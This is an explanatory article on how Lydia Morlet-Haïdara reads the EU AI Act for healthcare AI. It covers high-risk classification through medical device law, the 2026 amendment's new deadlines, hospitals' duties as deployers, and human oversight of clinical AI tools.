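# Lydia Morlet-Haïdara on how the EU AI Act applies to AI in healthcare

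## Who Lydia Morlet-Haïdara is and the law she interprets

Lydia Morlet-Haïdara is a French jurist who works on health law. She has directed the Institut Droit et Santé (Health Law Institute) since 1 September 2019, when she took over from Anne Laude (Inserm, 2020), and her term now runs until the end of 2029 (Inserm, 2024). The institute is a joint research unit of Université Paris Cité and Inserm, France's national institute for health and medical research. Its lawyers work alongside doctors, pharmacists, nurses and a computer scientist, and at the end of 2022 it had 64 people, 28 of them doctoral students. Experts who assessed it for Hcéres, France's research evaluation agency, noted that it planned to put more weight on AI, data protection and digital health (*Rapport d'évaluation de l'unité IDS*, 2024). The institute also runs the *Journal du droit de la santé et de l'assurance maladie*,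 which has more than six thousand subscribers.

Morlet-Haïdara interprets the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which French lawyers call the RIA. This account of her views rests on the fifteen slides of her *La régulation de l'intelligence artificielle en santé en France et en Europe* (2024), dated 20 June 2024, and the published description of a later podcast episode from MedShake Studio. The slides are notes for a talk, so many of her claims about the Act are half-sentences that she may well have qualified aloud.

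In the podcast, which is narrower, she discusses a report by a group called the Cercle P on the place of patients in the development of health AI. According to the companion episode, *IA en santé : les patients ont leur place*, the report is on Pfizer France's website. MedShake Studio, the podcast's producer, sums up one theme of her episode as the paradox that the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, protect patients but give nobody a reason to involve them. Because that wording is the producer's, it is weaker evidence of her position than the slides.

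### Her thesis: a pile of laws with a conformity framework on top

Morlet-Haïdara starts from the premise that many laws applied to medical AI before there were laws on AI. A French hospital that uses a diagnostic system must comply with data protection law, the EU's rules on medical devices and the patients' rights in the Public Health Code. On her concluding slide, she calls this an "empilement", or piling-up, of rules that are not specific to AI. French and European legislators were by then adding AI-specific rules, which lawyers would have to fit together with the old ones.

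Her account of data protection best shows how the layers of law build up. A developer who wants to train a system on French patient records needs one of the six legal bases in the GDPR. French law adds its own conditions for health data: the project must serve a public interest, and the developer must carry out an impact assessment. If the project fits one of the "reference methodologies" of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, the developer only has to file a declaration. Otherwise, the developer needs the CNIL's authorisation, unless the patients have consented. Another statute also applies to research on human subjects. She considers these requirements cumulative, very complex and likely to slow the use of health data. She also says that AI developers often work outside these rules because companies sell anonymised data, which the rules don't cover. The rules still apply to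 pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the patient's name.

She views the AI Act more favourably. Her conclusion mentions a fear that regulation will hold back innovation, but she ties that fear mainly to data protection law. She sees a benefit in the new framework because it gives developers conformity requirements on which they can build AI that people trust. She describes obligations that apply to a system from its design through its release to its monitoring in use, "un peu comme pour le médicament" (a bit like medicines). She ends with the reservation that much remains to be specified before anyone can apply these texts.

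Later events have supported her reservation. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, legislators explained in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, that technical standards and national authorities had arrived late, making the compliance burden "heavier than expected". They also warned against overlaps and inconsistent interpretations between the AI Act and sectoral laws, which is close to her complaint about piling-up. Her view of what slows innovation looks less secure, because by 2026 the legislators were treating the conformity framework itself as a source of cost, at least while its technical detail was missing.

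### The risk tiers

The AI Act bases the duties for an AI system on the harm it could do. Descriptions of the Act, including the European Commission's *AI Act* page, usually divide systems into four risk levels.

The top tier consists of nine practices that the Act now bans outright, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if the systems meet detailed requirements. The Commission's examples include AI in robot-assisted surgery. The third tier has transparency requirements. People who talk to a chatbot, for example, must be told that it is a machine. The Act does not regulate other systems. In its summary of the original proposal, the European Parliament put the great majority of AI systems in this last group, including video games and spam filters.

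Morlet-Haïdara reduces the Act's four risk levels to three: banned, high-risk and low-risk. For low-risk systems she mentions only a duty to tell people that the AI exists. This merges the transparency tier with the unregulated one, and so overstates what the Act requires of, for example, a program that sorts a clinic's incoming mail. The simplification has little effect on her argument, because she places nearly all health AI in the high-risk tier.

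She also notes that the bans do not concern health. That is broadly right, since none of the nine targets a medical practice, but the bans apply in hospitals as they do elsewhere, and the drafters considered medicine when writing some of them. The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education has an exception for medical and safety reasons. The ninth ban, which the 2026 amendment added, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The recitals exclude consensual medical uses, such as anatomical simulations and mammograms, from this ban. They also allow doctors, exceptionally, to generate such depictions for diagnosis or treatment when the patient cannot consent, as in an emergency.

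Her statement on the same slide that the Act does not apply to "open access" AI, such as ChatGPT, does not fit the law as adopted. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, but Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, that chapter covers the GPT models of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She may have had in mind the Act's partial exemption for systems under free and open-source licences, but ChatGPT is only free to try, not open-source, so the exemption would not apply. The chapter's duties fall on the company that develops the model, however, not on a doctor who types a question into ChatGPT.

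### Providers and deployers

Most of the Act's duties fall on one of two parties, and their definitions matter a great deal in a hospital. Article 3 defines both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the recent changes marked.

A *provider* is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. In healthcare the provider is usually the manufacturer. A university hospital that builds its own triage tool and starts using it under its own name is also a provider, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

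A *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A hospital that buys software to read scans is a deployer, and so is a self-employed radiologist who does the same. The case of a salaried radiologist is harder, but on the ordinary reading the hospital is the deployer, because the doctor uses the software under its authority.

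Morlet-Haïdara writes "utilisateur" (user), the term in the 2021 proposal, where the final text has "deployer". She explains the word as meaning the doctor or the institution. The proposal already defined the user as someone who uses a system under their own authority and outside private life, so the new term changed almost nothing in substance, and her statements about the user also apply to the deployer. "Deployer" is clearer, because an ordinary reader could take "user" to include the patient. A patient whose scan goes through the software is neither provider nor deployer, and much of her criticism of the Act starts from that fact.

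### Systems made outside the EU

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, and to deployers located in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers in other countries when the system's output (a prediction, recommendation, decision or piece of content) is used in the EU. The drafters added this rule to stop European companies from avoiding the law by sending data abroad for a high-risk system to process and bringing back only the result.

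Morlet-Haïdara says the Act applies as soon as the AI produces effects in Europe, even if it was made in China. She is right about the cases that matter most to a French hospital. If the hospital sends scans to a firm in Shenzhen and its radiologists rely on the report that comes back, the Act covers the firm. But her wording is slightly too broad, because the legal test is where people use the output. If a hospital in Shanghai uses an AI system to treat a French tourist, who flies home still affected by the treatment, there are effects in Europe even though the output was used in China.

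Ho-Dac (2024), a professor of private law at the Université d'Artois, also stresses this reach. She writes that the law requires organisations along the worldwide AI value chain to comply if their systems and models enter the EU market and people use them there. She counts the law's influence on the rest of the world among its main stakes.

### From the 2021 proposal to the dates now in force

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the French version, in Conseil de l'Union européenne's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2021), reached the Council on 22 April. After three years of negotiation, the final regulation was dated 13 June 2024, published in the Official Journal on 12 July, and in force from 1 August. Morlet-Haïdara's slides date from a week after the signing and three weeks before publication, which probably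 explains why she still lists the Act among European rules "en cours" (in progress) while citing its articles by number.

The Act's rules became binding in stages after it entered into force. For high-risk systems, the date depended on whether they were classed as high-risk through Annex I or Annex III. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including medical device law. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

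Delays to technical standards then disrupted the timetable. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so in practice many manufacturers apply the law by following the standards. The Commission requested the standards from the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. European Parliament Research reports that the bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

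In 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a wider simplification, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". Parliament voted for amendments in March 2026. It adopted the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*), six days before the Annex III rules would have started to apply. It postponed those rules by sixteen months and the Annex I rules by twelve.

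| Rules | Date in the 2024 text | Date since the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; the ninth ban applies from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, governance, most penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General date of application | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

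The amended *Article 113* postpones the rules for classifying high-risk systems, the requirements those systems must meet, and the duties of both providers and deployers, so a hospital gets the same extra time as the manufacturer.

Morlet-Haïdara gives 2026 as the year the Act applies. That was and still is the Act's general application date, but it was never the right date for most of the systems she discusses. She holds that most health AI systems are medical devices. Medical devices count as high-risk through Annex I, whose rules were due to apply in August 2027 even under the original calendar. With the amendment, her date is two years too early for them.

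If a company put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the new requirements apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception. Their providers and deployers must comply even if the design stays the same, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the deadline as August 2030. France has many public hospitals, and how long their older software stays outside the Act could depend on whether they count as public authorities for this purpose. Morlet-Haïdara does not address this question in her slides.

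## Which health AI counts as high-risk, and how medical device law decides it

Morlet-Haïdara reaches her claim that "almost all" health AI is high-risk through medical device law. She notes on one slide that most AI used in healthcare is a medical device, that devices need certification (the CE marking), and that the AI Act recognises this procedure, then gives her conclusion about high-risk systems on the next. She does not explain the step between them, but Article 6 of the Act provides it. Under that article, AI that is a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to check it before sale.

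### When software is a medical device

For the first step she cites the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017). The case concerned a 2014 French decree that required certification for software that helps doctors prescribe medicines. The trade association Snitem and the manufacturer Philips France challenged the decree, and a French court referred the case to the EU court. The EU court held that, under the directive then in force, a program is a medical device if one of its functions uses a patient's own data to detect, for example, contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. According to Soulier Avocats' *What type of software is to be considered as a medical device*, the program need not act directly on the body.

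Morlet-Haïdara writes, without qualification, that software falls into the category of medical devices, which is broader than the ruling. The Court's answer covers only the function in question, so the prescribing module of a hospital's record system can be a device while the billing module is not. The French medicines agency turned the ruling into a decision chart, ANSM's *Logigramme décisionnel* (2019), with three main questions: whether the software takes in data about a particular patient, whether it does more with the data than store, archive, losslessly compress, transmit or simply search them, and whether this processing benefits individual patients. The MDR has since replaced the directive, but it still requires a medical purpose, so these questions remain useful.

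### Device classes and Rule 11

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Rule 11, in Annex VIII, covers software:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
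- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

The manufacturer of an ordinary class I device certifies it alone. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must take part.

Morlet-Haïdara says AI software is often in class IIb. That is plausible for tools that help detect strokes or cancers, but she gives no figures, and diagnostic software is in class IIa by default. The software counts as high-risk under the AI Act in either class, but the class affects how closely the notified body examines the device.

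Her claim that ANSM gives the "final validation" is wrong for ordinary device software. Once the notified body has issued its certificate, the manufacturer affixes the CE marking and can sell the device across the EU. ANSM supervises the market and the French notified bodies, but it does not approve each device the way a medicines agency approves a drug. The ruling she cites also contradicts her claim. According to Lexgo's *Court of Justice Finds Prescription-support Software to Be a Medical Device* (2017), the judges held that member states may not impose additional certification on software that already bears the CE marking as a device.

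### The two routes in Article 6

Article 6(1) sets two conditions for the Annex I route, and a system must meet both. The AI must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I includes both the MDR and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, the IVDR.

The most useful guidance for devices comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of member states' representatives. Its June 2025 document, which the EU's AI Board also endorsed, applies the two conditions to each device class (MDCG, 2025). AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk. Class I devices are high-risk only if they are sterile devices, measuring devices or reusable surgical instruments, which need a notified body. A device's MDR class affects whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, but being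 high-risk does not raise its MDR class. A change to Rule 11 would therefore also change which systems are high-risk.

Lawyers disagree about class I devices. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) argues that manufacturers of these devices cannot escape high-risk status by self-certifying. The firm relies on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which treat some self-assessment as equivalent to an outside check. But the draft does this only where the law makes self-assessment conditional on applying harmonised standards, as the toy rules do, and Osborne Clarke acknowledges that the MDR has no such condition. MDCG's reading is therefore the better one, though neither its guidance nor the Commission's draft is binding.

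Under Article 6(2), AI can also count as high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, a route Morlet-Haïdara does not discuss. Several of these uses concern health, including deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, pricing health insurance, and sorting emergency calls and patients. In its draft, the Commission also interprets the entry on biometric categorisation broadly. Osborne Clarke cites the draft's example of a system that analyses how patients walk and assigns them to early or advanced stages of a disease.

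Article 6(3) makes an exception to this second route. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people or to devices that are high-risk through Annex I.

### Six test cases

| System | Medical device? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Image-reading tool | Yes, class IIa or above | Yes, through Annex I |
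| Emergency triage software | Yes, if it makes a clinical assessment | Yes, through Annex I or Annex III |
| Bed-planning tool | Normally no | Normally no |
| Note-taking assistant | No, if it only transcribes | Only if a clinical function makes it a device of class IIa or above |
| Software a hospital builds for itself | Often | Not through Annex I, but yes if it has an Annex III use |
| General chatbot used by a doctor | No, unless its maker intends a medical purpose | Normally no |

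The image-reading tool illustrates her argument well. It analyses one patient's scan to inform a diagnosis, so Rule 11 puts it in class IIa or higher. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* lists diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support as typical examples of software that a notified body must assess.

Triage software is high-risk even when it is not a medical device. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that ranks patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. If the software does make a clinical assessment, it may be a medical device and also be high-risk under Annex I. A developer gains little by arguing that a nurse or doctor makes the final decision, because the draft also classifies a tool that only alerts a call-taker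 to a possibly life-threatening call as high-risk.

The bed-planning tool falls outside the emergency entry, because the same European Commission draft excludes appointment scheduling and systems that estimate healing times to manage rooms and beds. It would also normally fail ANSM's third question, because it uses patients' data to run the hospital. That answer could change if the manufacturer also sold the tool as a way to decide which patients are well enough to go home.

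Note-taking assistants are harder to classify. A program that only turns speech into text does little more than store and transmit information. The Commission's draft also excludes transcription of emergency calls, even when the software picks out keywords. But many assistants write summaries, which leave out information, so it is hard to call this lossless compression. It is safer to classify these assistants by what the summary is for. An assistant that only documents the visit is an administrative tool, but a function that suggests a diagnosis or warns about a drug interaction is probably a device under the 2017 ruling.

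Software that a hospital builds for its own patients can fall outside the high-risk category because it does not always need a notified body. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution make such devices without one if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs and the institution does not transfer the device to another legal entity. MDCG concludes that these in-house devices do not meet the conditions of Article 6(1) of the AI Act. An image-reading tool can therefore be high-risk when a company sells it but not when a hospital builds the same tool, although the danger to the patient is the same. The exemption does not cover Annex III, so a triage tool that a university hospital builds for itself is still high-risk.

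A general chatbot does not become a medical device when a doctor asks it about a patient, because its status depends on the purpose its maker intended. However, Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's draft as including in that purpose foreseeable uses that the maker has not clearly excluded in its documents, advertising and terms. A hospital that adapts a chatbot into a diagnostic tool may take on the developer's duties.

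"Almost all" is therefore accurate for AI in medical devices but too broad for AI in healthcare as a whole. The French government's *Stratégie données et intelligence artificielle* (esante.gouv.fr) says more accurately that the Act classes most medical devices containing AI as high-risk. Much of the software that hospitals use to manage beds, appointments and letters is outside that group.

### Prohibited practices and ChatGPT

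Morlet-Haïdara's remark that the bans do not concern health needs one more qualification. MDCG points out that the prohibited practices in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50 apply whatever a device's class. A CE marking does not exempt a device from these rules. If a hospital appraised its nurses with a device certified for detecting patients' emotions, the ban on emotion recognition at work would apply.

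The Act regulates both ChatGPT and the model it is built on, although Morlet-Haïdara places ChatGPT outside the Act. A company that offers a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For the most capable models, it must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Because ChatGPT is an AI system, the Act's chatbot rules and bans apply to it too.

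The 2026 amendment strengthened central supervision of such products. According to its recitals, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both the model and the system. Morlet-Haïdara is closer to correct if she meant only that ChatGPT is not a high-risk system when a doctor consults it. But the general-purpose rules do not require anyone to show that its medical answers are clinically reliable, whereas a notified body would require this of a diagnostic device.

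### One assessment for two laws

Morlet-Haïdara is right about the procedure when she notes that the Act recognises device certification. Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer of a high-risk device follows the MDR's conformity assessment, and the notified body checks as part of it that the device meets the AI Act's requirements. The manufacturer draws up a single set of technical documentation and can add the Act's quality and risk management requirements to the systems it already runs under the MDR.

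An MDR certificate is not enough on its own, though a reader could take the note to mean that it is. For an image-reading tool, the MDR requires clinical evidence that the tool works for its intended use. The AI Act also requires the manufacturer to use training data that represents the intended patients, examine that data for bias, and ensure that the system logs events automatically. MDCG says that the device regulations "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems" and that the two laws apply simultaneously.

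A single assessment also requires notified bodies competent in both medical devices and AI. Under the 2026 amendment, bodies already notified under the MDR can assess AI requirements if the authorities have checked their independence and expertise, among other points. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to devices. They can make a single application under both laws only if the device legislation provides for one.

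### What the 2026 amendment changed for devices

Annex I has two sections, and the medical technology industry wanted its products moved from one to the other. For products in Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly alongside the product law. For products in Section B, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU writes the corresponding requirements into the product law instead.

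Taylor Wessing reports that Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to Section B, but the final compromise kept them in Section A. Machinery did move to Section B. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), published by the European medical device industry association MedTech Europe, attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany.

The amendment did give device makers some relief besides the extra year:

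- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit particular AI Act requirements because a Section A law already gives equivalent or better protection. The overall level of protection must not fall.
- AI used only for convenience, efficiency or other functions unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- Manufacturers can test high-risk devices in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox (a test environment that the authorities supervise), subject to safeguards and to other law on such testing.

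The narrower definition of a safety component will probably help equipment makers more than makers of diagnostic software. An AI feature that saves energy in a scanner may no longer count as high-risk, but a program that reads the scans is itself a medical device, so its classification does not depend on whether it is also a safety component.

### The pending revision of the MDR

The Commission reopened the question of Section B on 16 December 2025, when it proposed a reform of the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the proposal would move both regulations to Section B. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would also relax the classification of certain devices and abolish fixed five-year recertification.

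These two changes would affect Morlet-Haïdara's argument differently. If device law moved to Section B, an AI device that needs a notified body would still be high-risk, because Article 6(1) applies to both sections, but its detailed requirements would come from device law instead of the AI Act. Moving software into lower device classes could take some of it out of the high-risk category, if it no longer needed a notified body.

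The reform was still a proposal on 6 December 2026. Parliament's public health committee had adopted a position that kept most of the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before the law changes, so devices are still in Section A.

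### The dispute over double regulation

MedTech Europe wants manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Device makers already manage risks, gather clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale, and a second law covering the same subjects can add paperwork without making devices safer. Speakers at an industry conference in Barcelona also called for a more streamlined framework, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. The legislators partly accepted this argument when they told the Commission to look for equivalent requirements.

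The recitals to the 2026 amendment also give reasons for keeping the Act's requirements. They list risks particular to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency, and describe the Act as complementing product law without duplicating it. For example, a biased image-reading tool can perform well on average but miss more disease in a group that was underrepresented in its training data. A good clinical evaluation may reveal this bias, but the AI Act requires the manufacturer to check the data for it.

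Morlet-Haïdara's slides predate this dispute, but her complaint about piled-up rules fits the industry's case for a single route, while her approval of a conformity framework for trustworthy AI is a reason to keep the requirements. A move to Section B could satisfy both concerns if the EU first wrote equivalent AI requirements into device law. The legislators ordered the Commission to do this for machinery, with the new requirements to apply by 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing says the outcome for devices will depend on the final text of the reform and on whether the follow-up rules and standards are ready by that same date.

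## What manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians must do

Morlet-Haïdara's comparison with medicines suits manufacturers, whose duties run from design to follow-up. It is less useful to hospitals because they have their own duties when they use high-risk AI. In her slides, she mentions those duties only when discussing human oversight. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028, but other laws already require hospitals to do several of the same tasks.

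### The provider's duties, stage by stage

Starting at the design stage, the provider must identify and reduce the risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. Besides the data checks and automatic logs described above, it must make the system accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose and give people the means to oversee it. It must also write instructions that state the system's purpose, known limits, measured accuracy and the oversight it needs. Most of the hospital's duties refer back to these instructions, so vague instructions weaken the protection at every later stage.

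Before release, the provider completes the conformity assessment, signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. It must keep the documentation for ten years.

After release, the provider must collect data on how the system performs in real use and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the provider has reason to think the system breaches the Act, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and warn deployers where appropriate. It must also report serious incidents, but Article 73 narrows this duty for medical devices because device law already has a reporting system. The manufacturer reports injuries under the MDR, and the AI Act adds only reports of breaches of fundamental rights obligations. A tool that misses disease mainly in one ethnic group might require both kinds of report.

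### The hospital's duties under Article 26

A hospital that deploys a high-risk system must:

- take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk;
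- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell staff and their representatives before it uses a system to which those staff will be subject.

The main French guidance on these duties is *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins*, a draft by the national health authority (HAS) and the CNIL. Renner, Valois and colleagues (2026) stress that a hospital must still monitor how a system performs locally, even if it has the CE marking. They also report the European Commission's view that giving staff the instructions is not enough training.

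The draft repeatedly lists a fundamental rights impact assessment among the deployer's duties, "le cas échéant" (where applicable). Article 27 requires this assessment only for Annex III systems, and only from certain deployers, chiefly public bodies and private bodies that provide public services. A public hospital therefore needs one for triage software but not for a tool that reads scans. For the scan-reading tool, it will usually need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR instead.

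### When a hospital becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a hospital takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by turning a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool.

Renner and colleagues warn more broadly that any use outside the instructions carries this risk. A radiologist who runs an adults-only tool on a child's X-ray once has departed from the instructions, but that seems unlikely to count as a substantial modification of the system. A department that routinely uses the tool on children is more likely to have made one, because the Act's definition includes a change to the purpose for which the system was assessed.

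A hospital that builds its own device is both provider and deployer under the AI Act. But if the in-house exemption covers the device, it is not high-risk under Annex I, so the hospital's main obligations come from the MDR.

### Human oversight

Morlet-Haïdara accurately explains Article 14, on human oversight. Oversight begins at the design stage, and the doctor may later have a duty to monitor the system. It includes the power to stop the system or disregard its result. She also notes the article's warning about relying too much on the machine. Her slide calls this "biais d'autonomisation", but the usual term is automation bias ("biais d'automatisation"), the tendency to accept an answer because a machine produced it.

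Morlet-Haïdara rightly says only that the duty of human oversight *may* fall on the doctor. Article 14 requires the provider to build software that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose competent people to oversee its use. A self-employed radiologist, as deployer, bears the duty directly. A salaried radiologist supervises the software on the hospital's behalf, and the hospital is responsible under the Act if it gave the radiologist no training or no time.

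She concludes that oversight is good in principle but difficult to implement, without listing the difficulties. Renner and colleagues name several difficulties, saying that no standard exists for who should supervise, with what qualifications, when, or how many of the results that person should check. They recommend that a professional review every result when the decision has a major effect on the patient's care, and say that lighter checks are enough for non-clinical uses.

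The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and the French authorities HAS and the CNIL find no exception that fits healthcare. On their reading, a department may not let software clear "normal" X-rays that no professional looks at, however accurate the software is. This gives up much of the time that a very good tool could save. The draft acknowledges the problem for mass screening and calls for a democratic debate about what society wants to allow. The national strategy, Health Data Hub's *Stratégie intelligence artificielle et données de santé 2025-2028* (2025), suggests a more modest change for breast cancer screening, in which AI could sometimes replace the second of the two readings but one radiologist would still see every image.

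Checking every result does not prevent automation bias either. A radiologist who looks at the software's answer before the X-ray has formally supervised the system, but may have done little more than agree with it. HAS and the CNIL therefore suggest training exercises in which staff must find errors inserted on purpose, and regular audits of the cases that the software missed, both of which test whether oversight works.

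### "Garantie humaine" in French law

The French version of the idea, "garantie humaine" (a human guarantee), is older than the Act. Morlet-Haïdara credits the national ethics committee, the CCNE, with promoting it during the reform that led to the 2021 bioethics law. In *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation*, Gruson (2018) welcomed the committee's support for a principle that left professionals and patients much room for initiative.

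Morlet-Haïdara writes that Article L. 4001-3 is supposed to express this principle but that its wording is disappointing ("formulation décevante"). She gives no reason on her slide, but one may be that the passages she quotes require the doctor to ensure that the patient is informed, and the designer to ensure that users can understand the system, but give nobody a duty to supervise it or the power to stop it. She adds that European law "heureusement" (fortunately) took up the idea.

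The medical press has been more generous to this article. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, the bioethics law uses it to enshrine the human guarantee, and the lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu describes the aim as keeping humans in control of the machine. The provision helps with that aim by giving doctors access to the data and the results. But a doctor can fully inform a patient about a system that nobody is checking, so Morlet-Haïdara's critical reading of the text is better.

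David Gruson, who works on such supervision with the organisation Ethik-IA, praises the AI Act rather than the French article. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin before the Act's adoption, he calls it "une avancée majeure" (a major advance) that makes the human guarantee binding on both designers and users. He and Morlet-Haïdara agree about the European text, but he is more confident that it can work. His model is a "college" of professionals and patients who review a system over time, and he counts about a dozen such supervision schemes already running in fields including dentistry, radiology and pathology. By reviewing past cases, a group can notice a pattern of errors that one doctor would miss. However, the Act does not require such a group, and Théard-Jallu asked in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Bientôt un IA Act et une garantie humaine en santé* who will check that anyone applies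 the guarantee. Gruson expected the CNIL to do so. For AI in medical devices, the national strategy relies on the existing device authorities and reporting channels.

### An example: a fracture-detection tool

Suppose the radiology department of a public hospital wants software that marks possible fractures on emergency X-rays.

Before purchase, the manufacturer must have its certificate and supply the instructions. The hospital checks that the certificate covers the planned use and that the manufacturer validated the tool on similar patients. If the evidence covers only adults, the department must exclude children or choose another product. HAS and the CNIL advise the hospital to secure contract terms that include access to the logs, help after an incident and advance notice of updates. The supplier may reuse patients' images for its own purposes only if the hospital agrees in writing beforehand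 and the reuse complies with data protection law.

The hospital also completes its data protection assessment, trains the radiologists and makes someone responsible for the tool. The draft recommends a trial on local X-rays, including unusual cases, although the Act does not require one. A tool that performed well in the manufacturer's study may do worse with the hospital's own machines or with its older patients.

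Once the tool is in use, the radiologist confirms that each patient falls within its intended use, reads the X-ray and makes the decision. A radiologist who disagrees with the tool should record why. The hospital keeps the logs, tracks missed fractures and false alarms, and tests the tool again after a major update. The manufacturer monitors the tool's performance across all customers.

Suppose the software marks an elderly woman's hip as normal, the radiologist agrees, and she returns two days later with a displaced fracture. Article L. 5212-2 of the Public Health Code already requires a professional who learns of a serious incident with a device to report it to ANSM. The hospital should also inform the manufacturer, preserve the logs, re-examine recent X-rays that the software marked as normal, and stop using the tool if the fault could recur. The manufacturer investigates, makes its own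 report and, if it finds a defect, corrects the software and warns other hospitals. The logs also matter for the patient's claim because they can show whether the software missed the fracture or a doctor dismissed its warning.

### What French hospitals and clinicians are being told

The HAS and CNIL draft separates legal obligations from good practice. Its public consultation ran from 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026) from AP-HP, the Paris public hospital group. The draft says it creates no new duties, but its standard recommendations could serve as a reference in an audit, a certification visit or a lawsuit. Hospitals have a practical reason to follow them, because HAS added two AI criteria to its hospital certification from September 2025.

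The first recommended task is to list every AI system in use, with its supplier, purpose, legal status and risk level. A large hospital should set up an AI committee that includes clinicians, lawyers, engineers and patient representatives, while a medium-sized one can appoint a single person. A self-employed doctor needs no committee but remains responsible for the tools they choose.

The national strategy of November 2025 sets out plans to help with purchasing and training. These include an evaluation grid for hospitals and central purchasing bodies, a yearly map of AI uses, and compulsory training in digital health, particularly AI, for students in the later stages of health degrees. According to the strategy, the definition of the deployer's role still raises difficult questions.

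HAS's October 2025 guidance covers only generative AI, so it would help a doctor who drafts letters with a chatbot but not the radiologist in the example. Valois, Marc and Collignon (2025) explain how HAS developed it in *Premières clefs d'usage de l'IA générative en santé*. They found 148 potentially relevant publications, 107 of them only about how well the systems perform. They kept 17 that advised on use, and interviewed 31 people from companies, hospitals, public bodies and other groups. Their four principles are to learn, verify, assess and communicate. In practice, this means removing personal information from requests, checking the sources, limiting copy-and-paste and having a human validate every text.

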